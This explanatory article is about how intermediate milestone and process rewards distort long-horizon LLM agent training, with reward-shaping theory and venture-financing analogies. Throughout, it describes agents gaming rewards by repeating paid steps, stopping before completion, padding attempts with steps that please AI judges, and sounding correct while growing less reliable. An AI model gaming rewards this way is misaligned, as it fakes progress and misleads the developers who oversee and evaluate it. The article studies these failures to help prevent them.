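# How intermediate milestone rewards distort behaviour in long-horizon agent training

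## Why long tasks are given intermediate rewards

AI agents are programs, most now built around a large language model, that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website or editing a codebase. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The training software gives each attempt at a task a numerical score, called a reward, and updates the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The simplest scheme gives a single reward at the end if the agent completed the task correctly. On tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, agents learn slowly this way, and sometimes not at all, so developers add intermediate rewards for reaching a checkpoint or taking a step that looks good. These can help an agent reach the goal, but the agent may also learn to collect them without ever completing the task.

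A long task is one with a long horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between the starting state and completion. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on software repairs that took it an average of 83.7 turns, where a turn is one move by the agent and the environment's response.

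### How reward changes an agent

An agent might have to apply for a business licence through a six-page web form. It enters the applicant's details on page one and the company type on page two, uploads supporting documents on page five, and submits the form on page six. The company type determines which documents are required. A correct application takes 40 actions, each a click, a typed entry or an upload.

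An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the network, which takes in the instruction and everything that has happened so far and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Software samples text from these probabilities and turns it into clicks and keystrokes. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the opening page to submission or cut-off. Because the text is sampled, two rollouts on the same form usually differ, and training depends on those differences.

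*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every intermediate step earns zero and the agent receives a single outcome reward at the end. For the form, that reward is 1 if the site accepts a correct application and 0 otherwise.

A widely used training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares several rollouts of the same task. It gives each one an "advantage":

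advantage = (this rollout's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the form and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, the success gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. The update makes every action in the successful rollout more likely and every action in the other seven less likely. This is crude because a failed rollout may contain 39 correct actions and one wrong one, and all 40 become a little less likely. Over many attempts the errors tend to cancel, because correct actions appear more often in successes than in failures. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later result. With an outcome reward, training relies almost entirely on this slow averaging to do it.

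### Why the final result teaches so little

Success on a long task is rare at the start of training, and it quickly becomes rarer as the task gets longer. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple chain in which the agent must take H correct actions in a row. If it takes each one with probability ε, the whole attempt succeeds with probability ε to the power H. For a form that takes 40 actions, an agent that gets each action right 90% of the time completes the form about 1.5% of the time. If it gets each action right 95% of the time, it completes the form about 13% of the time.

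This rarity is a problem for GRPO because a group contributes nothing to the update if all its rollouts fail. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected share of such groups as (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds and G is the number of rollouts in a group. With eight rollouts, the share is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. For the licence form, where p is 1.5%, it would be about 89%.

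Waiting for an agent to succeed by chance takes many attempts, and the early policy may make success less likely. Yang, Cai and colleagues found that their untrained agents put most of their probability on actions that changed little or nothing, such as repeating a move that had already failed. These habits produced groups of attempts that all failed, which gave training no signal to correct the habits.

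An agent that fills in all six pages correctly but never presses the submit button scores 0, the same as one that gets stuck on its own name. Hu and colleagues report a similar result in eight rollouts of a task that required rebuilding a company's data warehouse. Two rollouts submitted an incomplete warehouse, five reached the limit on how much text the model could hold before they finished, and one built the complete warehouse but did not submit it. All eight scored zero. Even when one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the seven failures share the same negative advantage, so training penalises a near miss as heavily as a hopeless attempt.

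A pass-or-fail result is very useful, but it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1.5%, the result of a form-filling attempt carries about 0.11 bits on average. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the yield at under one bit per million tokens (the word fragments that a model generates) for tasks at the edge of what models could then do. The essay cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth far more than others.

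Some results also arrive too late. In an essay on using AI to automate AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy, which can eventually be judged by whether it made money. Training on that signal takes a lot of calendar time and yields few data points. Similarly, the licence office may take two months to approve or refuse the application. A developer who cannot wait that long will reward the confirmation page instead, so the "outcome" being rewarded is itself a checkpoint on the way to the office's decision. Whether a reward counts as outcome or intermediate therefore depends on where the developer decides the task ends.

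Outcome reward can still improve models on long tasks. Hou and colleagues trained two models on two kinds of long task with GRPO and pass-or-fail rewards, and scores rose in all four cases, by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. The smaller model went from 11.2% to 15.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They raised this to 25.7% by having a stronger model supply a short correction partway through a failed attempt and checking whether the weaker model could then finish. This method also judged corrections by the final result. Intermediate reward is therefore one of several answers to the problem, though a very common one. Chen and colleagues found that the field generally responds to longer tasks by creating step-by-step signals.

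### Milestones, process rewards and the AI's three jobs

An agent receives a milestone reward when it reaches a specified intermediate state, such as 0.1 for each page of a form it completes. It receives a process reward at every step or turn, based on a score of that step's quality, whether or not the step completes anything. A process reward model (PRM) supplies these scores. In the version described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the PRM estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the task and the steps so far, and the reward is log q. Because log q is never above zero, an extra step can't increase the total reward under this formula, whereas it does increase the total if the PRM gives every step a positive score.

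An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to score an agent's steps or results. It can serve as a PRM without special training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues list known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and weak reliability on complicated facts.

"AI-generated rewards" can mean that an AI chooses the milestones, detects whether the agent has reached them, or scores how good a step or state is. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used AI for all three when training a web-browsing agent at Google DeepMind. Gemini-2.5-pro wrote a list of subgoals for each task and checked whether the agent had reached them. A network trained on the results of those checks estimated progress between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent earned reward for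 increases in the estimate. A separate judge decided whether the whole task had succeeded.

The three jobs can go wrong separately. On the licence form, a poor choice of milestones might reward the agent for opening the help page. Poor detection might count page two as complete when a required box holds nonsense, and poor scoring might favour an agent that describes its caution at length. The textbook warns of this last case, in which a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps over valid ones and the agent learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

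Wang and colleagues checked how well their subgoals tracked success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, so the agent often found a valid route that the list did not include. The share of subgoals completed was a better measure, and was usually higher in successful attempts than in failed ones (AUROC 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These figures mix errors in choosing subgoals with errors in judging whether they were completed, and they come from an agent already trained with the method. Still, they are respectable, and the trained agent completed 43.0% of the test tasks, against 35.1% for the same base model trained with WebRL, an earlier method that relies on final outcomes. Because this compares two whole training methods, it is weaker evidence of the milestone reward's effect than a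 run with only that reward removed.

AI does not have to do any of these jobs during training. Hu and colleagues generate each task from a hidden, complete solution, so ordinary code can compare the agent's work with the correct intermediate state after every turn. This works only when somebody can write the solution in advance.

Intermediate rewards reliably restore variation within a group. In training runs for *SpeechGym* (2026), a system for training voice agents, 16% of groups produced any learning signal under outcome reward alone. With an added reward for each turn, 99.6% did, because failed conversations still differed in how many software tools the agent had called correctly. But this signal may not favour the rollouts that are closer to success. Yang, Cai and colleagues rewarded rollouts for reaching observations that were new within the attempt, only in groups where every rollout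 had failed. To test whether higher-scoring rollouts were closer to success, they resumed failed attempts from the exact point where they had ended. The difference between higher- and lower-scoring rollouts was small and statistically insignificant. The agents improved anyway, apparently because exploring was useful in itself.

### What counts as distortion

Reward hacking means gaining reward without serving the purpose the reward was meant to measure. Milestone gaming is reward hacking that targets an intermediate reward and harms the final goal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues observe that each added reward gives the policy something else to exploit, and that sparse rewards are therefore harder to hack.

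From here on, "distortion" means that intermediate reward rises during training while final success falls, or that final success stays below what the same agent reaches on outcome reward alone. A strange-looking rollout is not enough to show either. Anyone who logs both intermediate reward and final success can check the first condition. The second requires another training run on outcome reward alone, with the same starting model, tasks and budget. If the task is so hard that this run learns almost nothing, the agent trained with intermediate rewards can easily match its final success.

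An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows why the definition matters. In one variant, they rewarded the agent after each turn for its total progress so far instead of the change since the last turn, so it kept earning reward for work already done. More rollouts then reached the length limit before submitting, which looks like milestone gaming. On the test tasks, however, the agent did no worse than with outcome reward alone. Its average score was 0.29, against 0.25 with outcome reward alone, and the share of tasks it fully solved at least once in five tries was 0.06 in both cases. Rewarding the change since the last turn raised that share to 0.11, so the variant did give up a possible gain.

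Distortion takes several forms, which the licence application can illustrate:

- The agent repeats a paid step, clearing a field on page one and filling it in again to collect the page reward twice.
- It stops after collecting, with five pages complete and the application never submitted.
- It pads the attempt with steps that look good to a judge, such as lengthy checks that change nothing on the form, much as a firm engages in window dressing before a review.
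- It reaches a milestone in a way that spoils later work, choosing on page two the company type with the fewest boxes and so making the documents on page five wrong.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the classic example of an agent repeating a rewarded step. The agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing each pass to hit three targets that had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

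The case is slightly simpler than most modern ones because the targets supplied all the reward and finishing earned none. DeepMind (2020) nonetheless treats the targets as an intermediate reward that went wrong. It attributes the agent's circling to the reward changing which policy was best, rather than to a failure to learn. Any intermediate reward can do this unless it is potential-based, meaning that the agent loses what it earned for progress when it undoes that progress.

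## What reinforcement learning theory says about milestone pay

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average, whether from milestones or from finishing. A policy that reaches more milestones can therefore earn more than one that finishes more often. Simple arithmetic shows how large the milestone rewards must be for this to happen.

### When milestone pay reverses a ranking

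An agent could follow either of two policies on the licence form. Policy A first looks up the company's registered type. The lookup fails in 40% of attempts, and those attempts end before page one is complete, so they reach no milestones. In the other 60%, the agent fills in every page correctly, reaches all the milestones and usually gets the application accepted, which gives A an overall 0.5 probability of finishing. Policy B skips the lookup and picks the company type with the fewest boxes. It gets through every page and reaches all the milestones every time, but the type is usually wrong, so it finishes with probability 0.2.

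If finishing pays 1 and the milestones together pay M, the average rewards are:

A: 0.5 + 0.6M

B: 0.2 + M

Without milestone pay, A is 0.3 ahead. B collects 0.4M more from milestones, so B earns more once 0.4M exceeds 0.3, which means once M exceeds 0.75. If each milestone pays 0.1, the ranking depends on how many milestones the developer defines:

| Milestones at 0.1 each | Average reward, A | Average reward, B |
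|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Each milestone here earns at most a tenth of the final reward. A developer could put B ahead just by splitting the same form into more checkpoints and keeping the reward for each one the same.

More generally, let finishing pay R, let p be a policy's probability of finishing, and let m be the average share of the milestone pay that it collects. If A finishes more often than B, B still earns more whenever

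M × (m_B − m_A) > R × (p_A − p_B)

B can outscore A only if it collects more milestone reward. If finishing requires every milestone, a policy that always finishes collects all the milestone reward, and no value of M can put another policy ahead of it. The ranking can reverse only on tasks where even the policy that finishes most often sometimes fails, as is the case for most long tasks.

The inequality also limits how much milestone pay can reduce final success. When the agent can collect each milestone reward only once, m lies between 0 and 1, so the success rate of the policy with the highest average reward is at most M/R below that of the best finisher. With total milestone pay of 0.1 and a final reward of 1, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies to the policy with the highest average reward, which training may not find.

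Rewarding each milestone only once is a common precaution, but the example shows that it isn't enough, since neither policy collects any reward twice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that, in reward functions written by language models, a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which rollouts score best.

### What one-time milestones buy, and what they cost

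Developers accept this risk because milestones speed up learning. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) calculated the size of this speed-up in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They studied tasks in which the result of each action is certain, reaching the goal earns a reward of B, and reaching any milestone earns a reward of B_I. The milestones are "one-way", so the agent can reach each one at most once per attempt. An example is unlocking a door that then stays unlocked.

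They measured learning time in rounds of value iteration, a procedure that estimates the reward obtainable from each state. Each round carries the effect of a reward back by one step. With a goal reward alone, learning takes as many rounds as there are steps from start to goal, because the starting state's estimate stays at zero until then. In one small maze this took 8 rounds. With milestones that every route must pass in the same order (the "single-path" case), the number of rounds falls to the longest gap between consecutive rewards, which was 3 in the same maze. On a form that takes 40 actions, with at most 8 actions between milestones, it would fall from 40 to 8.

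Zhai and colleagues also tested this with Q-learning, a method that learns such estimates by trial and error. After 36 practice attempts at a single-path maze, all 100 agents trained with milestone rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of the 100 trained without them.

In the single-path case, the speed-up has no downside because every successful route collects the same milestones. The highest-valued actions therefore still follow the shortest route, whatever the ratio of B to B_I. But the proof assumes that actions have deterministic results. Even if policies A and B were attempting a single-path form, policy B would still overtake policy A, because A's lookup sometimes fails.

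In the "multi-path" case, every route passes some minimum number of milestones, but different routes pass different ones. A longer route with more milestones can collect more reward than a short one. The web-browsing agent described earlier often succeeded without completing every listed subgoal, so its tasks resemble this case.

Zhai and colleagues showed this in a grid maze with three routes, each blocked by locked doors. Picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. When the reward for reaching the goal was 10 points, the agents settled on a 24-step route that collected 12 points from keys and doors. When it was 1,000, they took the shortest route, about 12 steps, and collected about 4 points from keys and doors. All 100 agents reached the goal in both versions, so the milestones did no harm by the definition of distortion used here. They would have done harm if each attempt had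 ended after 20 steps.

The ratio B/B_I therefore matters, and Zhai and colleagues give conditions on it that are sufficient for the agent to behave well. The conditions use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and h, the smallest number of steps between milestones. Far from the goal, the highest-valued actions lead to the nearest milestone if

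γ + γ^h ≤ 1 and B/B_I < 1/(1 − γ^h)

This is very restrictive. With γ = 0.9, the milestones must be at least 22 steps apart, and at that spacing the goal's reward can be at most about 1.1 times the reward for one milestone. For γ + γ^h > 1, Zhai and colleagues give a different range for this ratio, from 1/(1 − γ^h) to (1 − γ)/γ^(1+h), but the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so no ratio satisfies it.

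A separate condition applies once the agent can reach the goal without passing another milestone. Suppose the goal is d steps away and the nearest milestone is d_I steps away. If B/B_I is at least 1/(1 − γ^h), the agent heads straight for the goal when

d < d_I + log_(1/γ) [B / (B_I + γ^h B)] and d < d_I + h − 1

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and milestones four steps apart, a goal with five times the reward of a milestone can be one step further away than the milestone and still attract the agent. With 500 times the reward, it can be two steps further away. If the ratio of goal reward to milestone reward, B/B_I, is below 1/(1 − γ^h), where h is the number of steps between milestones, the goal has to be nearer than the milestone to attract the agent.

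A large final reward breaks the first condition far from the goal but helps to satisfy the second close to it. Neither condition is necessary. The maze agents trained with ratios of 5 and 500 all reached the goal, although both groups violated the first condition. The conditions are better evidence of the direction in which the ratio shifts behaviour than of what ratio to choose.

### Rewards that the agent can collect again

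If the agent can return to a milestone and collect again, m in the inequality has no upper limit of 1. Zhai and colleagues give a small example in which the goal pays 10, a neighbouring state pays 100 each time the agent enters it or stays in it, and γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

Leaving for the goal is worth 10, so the agent never leaves, however long it trains. Staying is worth more than leaving whenever B_I/(1 − γ) exceeds B, so any repeatable reward above 1 is enough here. With γ = 0.99, any reward above 0.1 would be enough.

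They saw something similar in a small game of Pacman. The player wins by eating every food pellet and loses if the ghost catches it. Winning paid 10 and losing cost 10 in every version, and Zhai and colleagues varied the rest:

| Intermediate reward | Win rate after 1,000 episodes | Win rate after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 93.6% | 97.9% |
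| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for each pellet made learning much faster and left the final win rate about the same. Even a reward of 10 per pellet, equal to the reward for winning, did not hurt performance. This fits the inequality, because winning requires eating every pellet, so no losing policy can collect more pellet reward than a winning one.

The survival reward is different because the agent collects it at every step, whether or not it is getting closer to winning. The agent learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. At 2,500 episodes its win rate was 83 percentage points below that of the agent with no intermediate reward, so the survival reward distorted behaviour at that training budget. But the win rate was still climbing, from 2.2% at 1,500 episodes to 12.9% at 2,500, so the experiment doesn't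 establish whether the reward changed the best policy or only made learning very slow.

Zhai and colleagues advise giving only small rewards for repeatable events. They note that OpenAI's reward table for the video game Dota 2 fits this pattern. Winning was worth 5, and destroying a barracks, which can happen only once per building, was worth 6. Gaining gold, which players do constantly, was worth 0.006. Small rewards still add up over a long game, though, so the total an agent could collect is the important figure.

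### Charging for lost progress

The best-known example of a repeatable reward comes from an agent trained to ride a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted the agent to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

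Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short track. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now total 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

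Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of progress. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the licence form, the potential could be 0.1 for each completed page. If we ignore the discount, an agent gains 0.1 when it completes page one. It loses 0.1 if it clears a required field and gains 0.1 again when it refills the field, so repeating the step adds no net reward.

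The extra rewards cancel over a whole rollout, because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Without a discount, the sum over T steps is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀

With a discount, the shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀. The starting potential Φ₀ is the same for every policy that begins in the same place. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero, so the γ^T Φ_T term disappears. For a task that does end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the condition that the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, which is usually met by setting that potential to zero. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

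The same result holds action by action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the reward for the move and E is the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

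Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, so it is the new value of each action. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action does not change.

For policies A and B, suppose the potential is M times the share of milestones reached and returns to zero when the attempt ends. When B completes every page, it earns M along the way and loses M at the end. A also earns and then loses M if its lookup succeeds, and does neither if the lookup fails. A's average reward is therefore 0.5 and B's is 0.2, whatever M is. Ordinary one-time milestone rewards are potential-based shaping without the final deduction, so they return the averages to 0.5 + 0.6M for A and 0.2 + M for B.

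Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe for every task. Other milestone rewards can still be harmless in a particular task, as the Pacman pellets showed, but the developer has to know something about that task, such as that no losing policy can collect more pellets than a winning one.

### What the final charge does to the learning signal

Shaping can help even though later deductions cancel the added reward, because the reward arrives earlier. A method that judges each action by what follows it can learn immediately from the 0.1 for completing page two, instead of waiting for the licence office's answer. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent would then only have to look one step ahead to find the best action.

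Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated this for a grid in which the agent had to pick up flags in order. They estimated the steps remaining from the share of subgoals left, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. The agent was therefore rewarded for reaching milestones but could not gain by repeating them.

The benefit disappears if training uses only each rollout's total reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the final potential is zero and only the goal is rewarded, all rollouts that miss the goal have the same total. GRPO, as described earlier, would then learn nothing from a group in which every rollout failed, because the final deduction removes the differences that milestone rewards are meant to create. A developer who trains on rollout totals has to give up either the extra signal or the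 theorem's guarantee. Keeping both requires a method that assigns credit to individual steps.

### Step limits, normalisation and unfinished training

Most agent training cuts off a rollout after a fixed number of steps, and this can break the cancellation. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. The agent therefore gets more for entering the end state with no reward of its own whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

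A rollout that reaches its step limit also has an end state, wherever the agent happens to be. If an agent runs out of steps with five pages of the licence form complete, it keeps 0.5 unless the software subtracts it. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, including at a cut-off. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it.

Score normalisation causes a different problem, which also affects ordinary milestone rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward in the group by the same number has no effect. Suppose four failed attempts at the licence form completed 0, 1, 2 and 5 pages. Their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60 whether the reward per page is 0.1 or 0.001. When every rollout in a group fails, milestone rewards therefore affect the update as strongly as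 a final reward would, however small they are. At the start of training on the licence form, every attempt fails in most groups. Keeping M well below 0.75 leaves A ahead of B on average reward, but most of the updates would come from groups where the size of M makes no difference.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that extra rewards can ruin an agent even when they cancel out. Wang trained language-model agents on tasks that included ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards could never total more than 0.1 over a rollout, while the reward for completing the task was 10. All eleven runs that kept this prediction reward and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy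 rose towards 100% while task success fell towards zero, because the agents settled into situations that were easy to predict.

The software had normalised the rewards of individual steps rather than the totals of whole rollouts. It pooled up to 200 steps from each group of four rollouts, so the calculation did not include the cancellation across a rollout. Reducing the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the prediction reward, though no better.

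Wang's experiment does not contradict the theorem, because its potential depended on the agent's own predictions, whereas Ng and colleagues assumed a potential that does not depend on the policy. The experiment does show that rewards that cancel to a small total can still distort behaviour if the training method never uses that total.

Even with correct end states and no normalisation, the theorem is about optimal policies, and training usually stops before finding one. Klassen notes that shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. But an agent whose training stops far from the optimum may have learned to collect the early rewards without yet learning that it will lose them at the end.

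Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a separate value for each action in each state, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner with the potentials as its first estimates. A bad potential therefore works like a bad first estimate, which the learner has to correct through experience. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that this holds exactly for neural networks, and also describes deep learning experiments in which adding the same constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

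### Wrong potentials and judges without one

An AI judge can be wrong about progress without changing which policy is best. Suppose the judge scores each state of the licence form from 0 to 1 and gives 0.8 to forms with the wrong company type, which have almost no chance of acceptance. If the developer uses these scores as potentials, the agent gains 0.8 as it fills in such a form and loses 0.8 when the attempt ends. The mistake may send training in the wrong direction for a long time, and a short run may never recover. But policy A still has the higher average reward, so more training on the same rewards can in principle correct the error.

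A judge that scores actions can create a lasting incentive for the wrong behaviour. Suppose it gives a reward of 0.02 for every action that looks careful. An agent that opens the help page and closes it again receives 0.04 and leaves the form unchanged. Doing this fifty times yields 2, twice the reward for a successful application. No potential function can produce these rewards, because without a discount the changes in potential around any closed loop add up to zero. More training makes the problem worse, since the agent gets better at maximising a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A developer can look for this in training logs by finding places where an agent returned to an earlier state and adding up the reward it received in between.

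Language-model agents complicate this because their input includes the history of the attempt. Even when the form is back as it was, the transcript is longer, so strictly the agent never returns to the same state. One could then define the potential as the total reward the judge has given so far, and every reward would count as a change in potential. The only safeguard left would be for the developer to subtract the whole total at the end of the rollout. Bahrpeyma describes a method called Generalized Reward Matching that allows almost any bonus on this basis. It must subtract every bonus in full by the end of the attempt, but can't subtract one before the agent has earned it. Its developers tested it only in small grid worlds.

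Even if the judge scores states instead of actions, the agent can exploit the reward if the developer rewards rises in the score without penalizing falls. It can let the score drop and then earn the same reward again by raising it, as the bicycle did on every lap.

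## What economic models of staged contracts predict

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, have much the same problem as developers of long-horizon agents. A company may need money for years before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so investors pay in stages, based on early results. Economists have modelled when this leads founders to improve the early results instead of the company. Their models leave out how an agent learns, but they show what encourages founders to fake progress and what deters them.

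### Why investors pay in stages

In staged financing, an investor releases money in instalments, each depending on progress so far. *Insider Investor and Information* gives the usual reason, which is that investors want to learn about the company before deciding whether to continue. Dahiya and Ray (2012), in *Staged investments in entrepreneurial financing*, show that staging is efficient because investors can abandon ventures with low early returns, which sorts good projects from bad. In their model it is also efficient to invest more in later rounds, when the investor knows more.

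An invented example shows what the option to abandon a project is worth. A startup needs $2.5 million now and another $3 million in a year. The project has a 30% chance of being weak, which would make the finished company worth $2 million, a 40% chance of being fair ($10 million), and a 30% chance of being strong ($20 million). The founder and the investor each own half. Neither knows the project's quality at the start, but a review after one year scores it low, middling or high, and the score matches the quality if nobody interferes.

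If the investor has to commit all $5.5 million at the start, their half of the company is worth $5.3 million on average, so they lose $0.2 million. With two instalments, the investor stops funding the company after a low score, because another $3 million would bring back only $1 million. The investor then makes an average profit of $0.4 million, so staging lets them fund a venture they would otherwise refuse.

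A milestone reward is added directly to a policy's total reward, whereas the second instalment of funding goes to the company rather than the founder. The founder still wants the instalment because her half of the company would be worth nothing without it.

### How a founder gains from window dressing

In Cornelli and Yosha's *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003), the investor keeps the option to abandon the project and uses short-term performance to decide whether to do so. This gives the founder a reason to engage in what the paper calls window dressing, which means biasing that performance upwards so that the investor is less likely to pull out.

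Suppose the founder in the example can inflate the results at no cost to herself, so that a low or middling score comes out one level higher half of the time. She has to decide whether to do this before she knows the project's quality. If she does, weak projects now survive in 15% of cases, and her half is worth $1 million in each, so her average payoff rises from $5.00 million to $5.15 million. The investor's average profit falls from $0.40 million to $0.10 million.

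Even an investor who knows all this does best to keep funding projects with middling scores and accept that some of the money will go into weak ones. Four in seven of these projects are now fair and three in seven are weak, but the investor's half of each is still worth about $3.3 million on average, more than the $3 million instalment.

In *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, an earlier version of their paper, Cornelli and Yosha (1997) state that under a plain mixture of debt and equity the entrepreneur will always manipulate the signal. Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. Manipulating the signal still makes the investor less likely to abandon the project, but it also makes the investor more likely to convert and take a large part of the company, which cuts the entrepreneur's profit. With suitable terms, the entrepreneur's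 expected loss from conversion outweighs the expected gain from the project's survival.

The example can show this if we leave out debt and describe everything in shares. The founder starts with 65% of the company and the investor with 35%. After a high score, and only then, the investor may raise its share to 55%, leaving her with 45%. These are the average payoffs in millions of dollars:

| Contract | Founder, if honest | Founder, if she inflates | Investor's profit, given what the founder prefers |
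|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 5.00 | 5.15 | 0.10 |
| Convertible | 5.30 | 5.10 | 0.10 |

Under the convertible contract, inflating the score rescues a weak project in 15% of cases, and her 65% of it is worth $1.3 million, for an average gain of about $0.20 million. But in 20% of cases it gives a fair project a high score. The investor then converts, and her stake falls from $6.5 million to $4.5 million, for an average loss of $0.40 million, so she does better by leaving the score alone. She also does better than she did by inflating it under the first contract, because no one now spends $3 million to finish a company worth $2 million.

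This works only because the founder does not know whether her project is weak. If she knew it was, she would lose nothing by inflating the score, because she could raise it only to a middling level, at which the investor could not convert. A language-model agent may well have this knowledge, since partway through a rollout it can often see from its own transcript that it is stuck.

### When preventing window dressing costs too much

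Cornelli and Yosha's model does not include the founder's effort. Laux (2026) includes it in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, and convertibles are then no longer effective. Convertibles deter window dressing by diluting the founder's stake after a high signal, but hard work also leads to high signals, so the same dilution weakens her incentive to work.

Laux looks at paying the founder when she fails the review. In the main version of the model, the investor uses the review to decide whether to replace her with a professional manager. Her effort, a, is the probability that she turns out to be suited to the job. A suited founder always produces a high signal, and an unsuited one does so with probability m, which she chooses in advance by manipulating the figures, at a cost of km²/2. Staying in charge gives her private benefits worth B, such as status.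 She receives an exit package Y_r if the investor replaces her, and Y_l if she stays and the company then does badly.

Manipulation changes her payoff only if she is unsuited, which has probability 1 − a. It then gives her B + Y_l instead of Y_r. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost, km, gives

m = (1 − a)(B + Y_l − Y_r) ÷ k

She therefore manipulates more when she is more likely to have something to hide, when she gains more from surviving the review, and when manipulation is easy. If Y_l is zero and the exit package equals B, she has no reason to manipulate.

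But the exit package uses up money that the founder could otherwise promise to investors. In Laux's numerical example, a is 0.6, B is 2 and k is 1.6. With the full exit package of 2, investors will provide at most 4.32. If the venture needs 4.78, the founder can afford an exit package of only 1.39. The formula then gives m of about 0.15, so investors replace about 34% of founders instead of the efficient 40%. Laux concludes that such ventures cannot be funded without some manipulation.

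The same analysis applies when the investor decides on a second instalment. A larger instalment makes it more important to stop bad projects but leaves less money to compensate the founder for stopping. She then manipulates more, which lets more bad projects continue. The distortion is worst in ventures that are short of money, where the option to abandon would be most useful.

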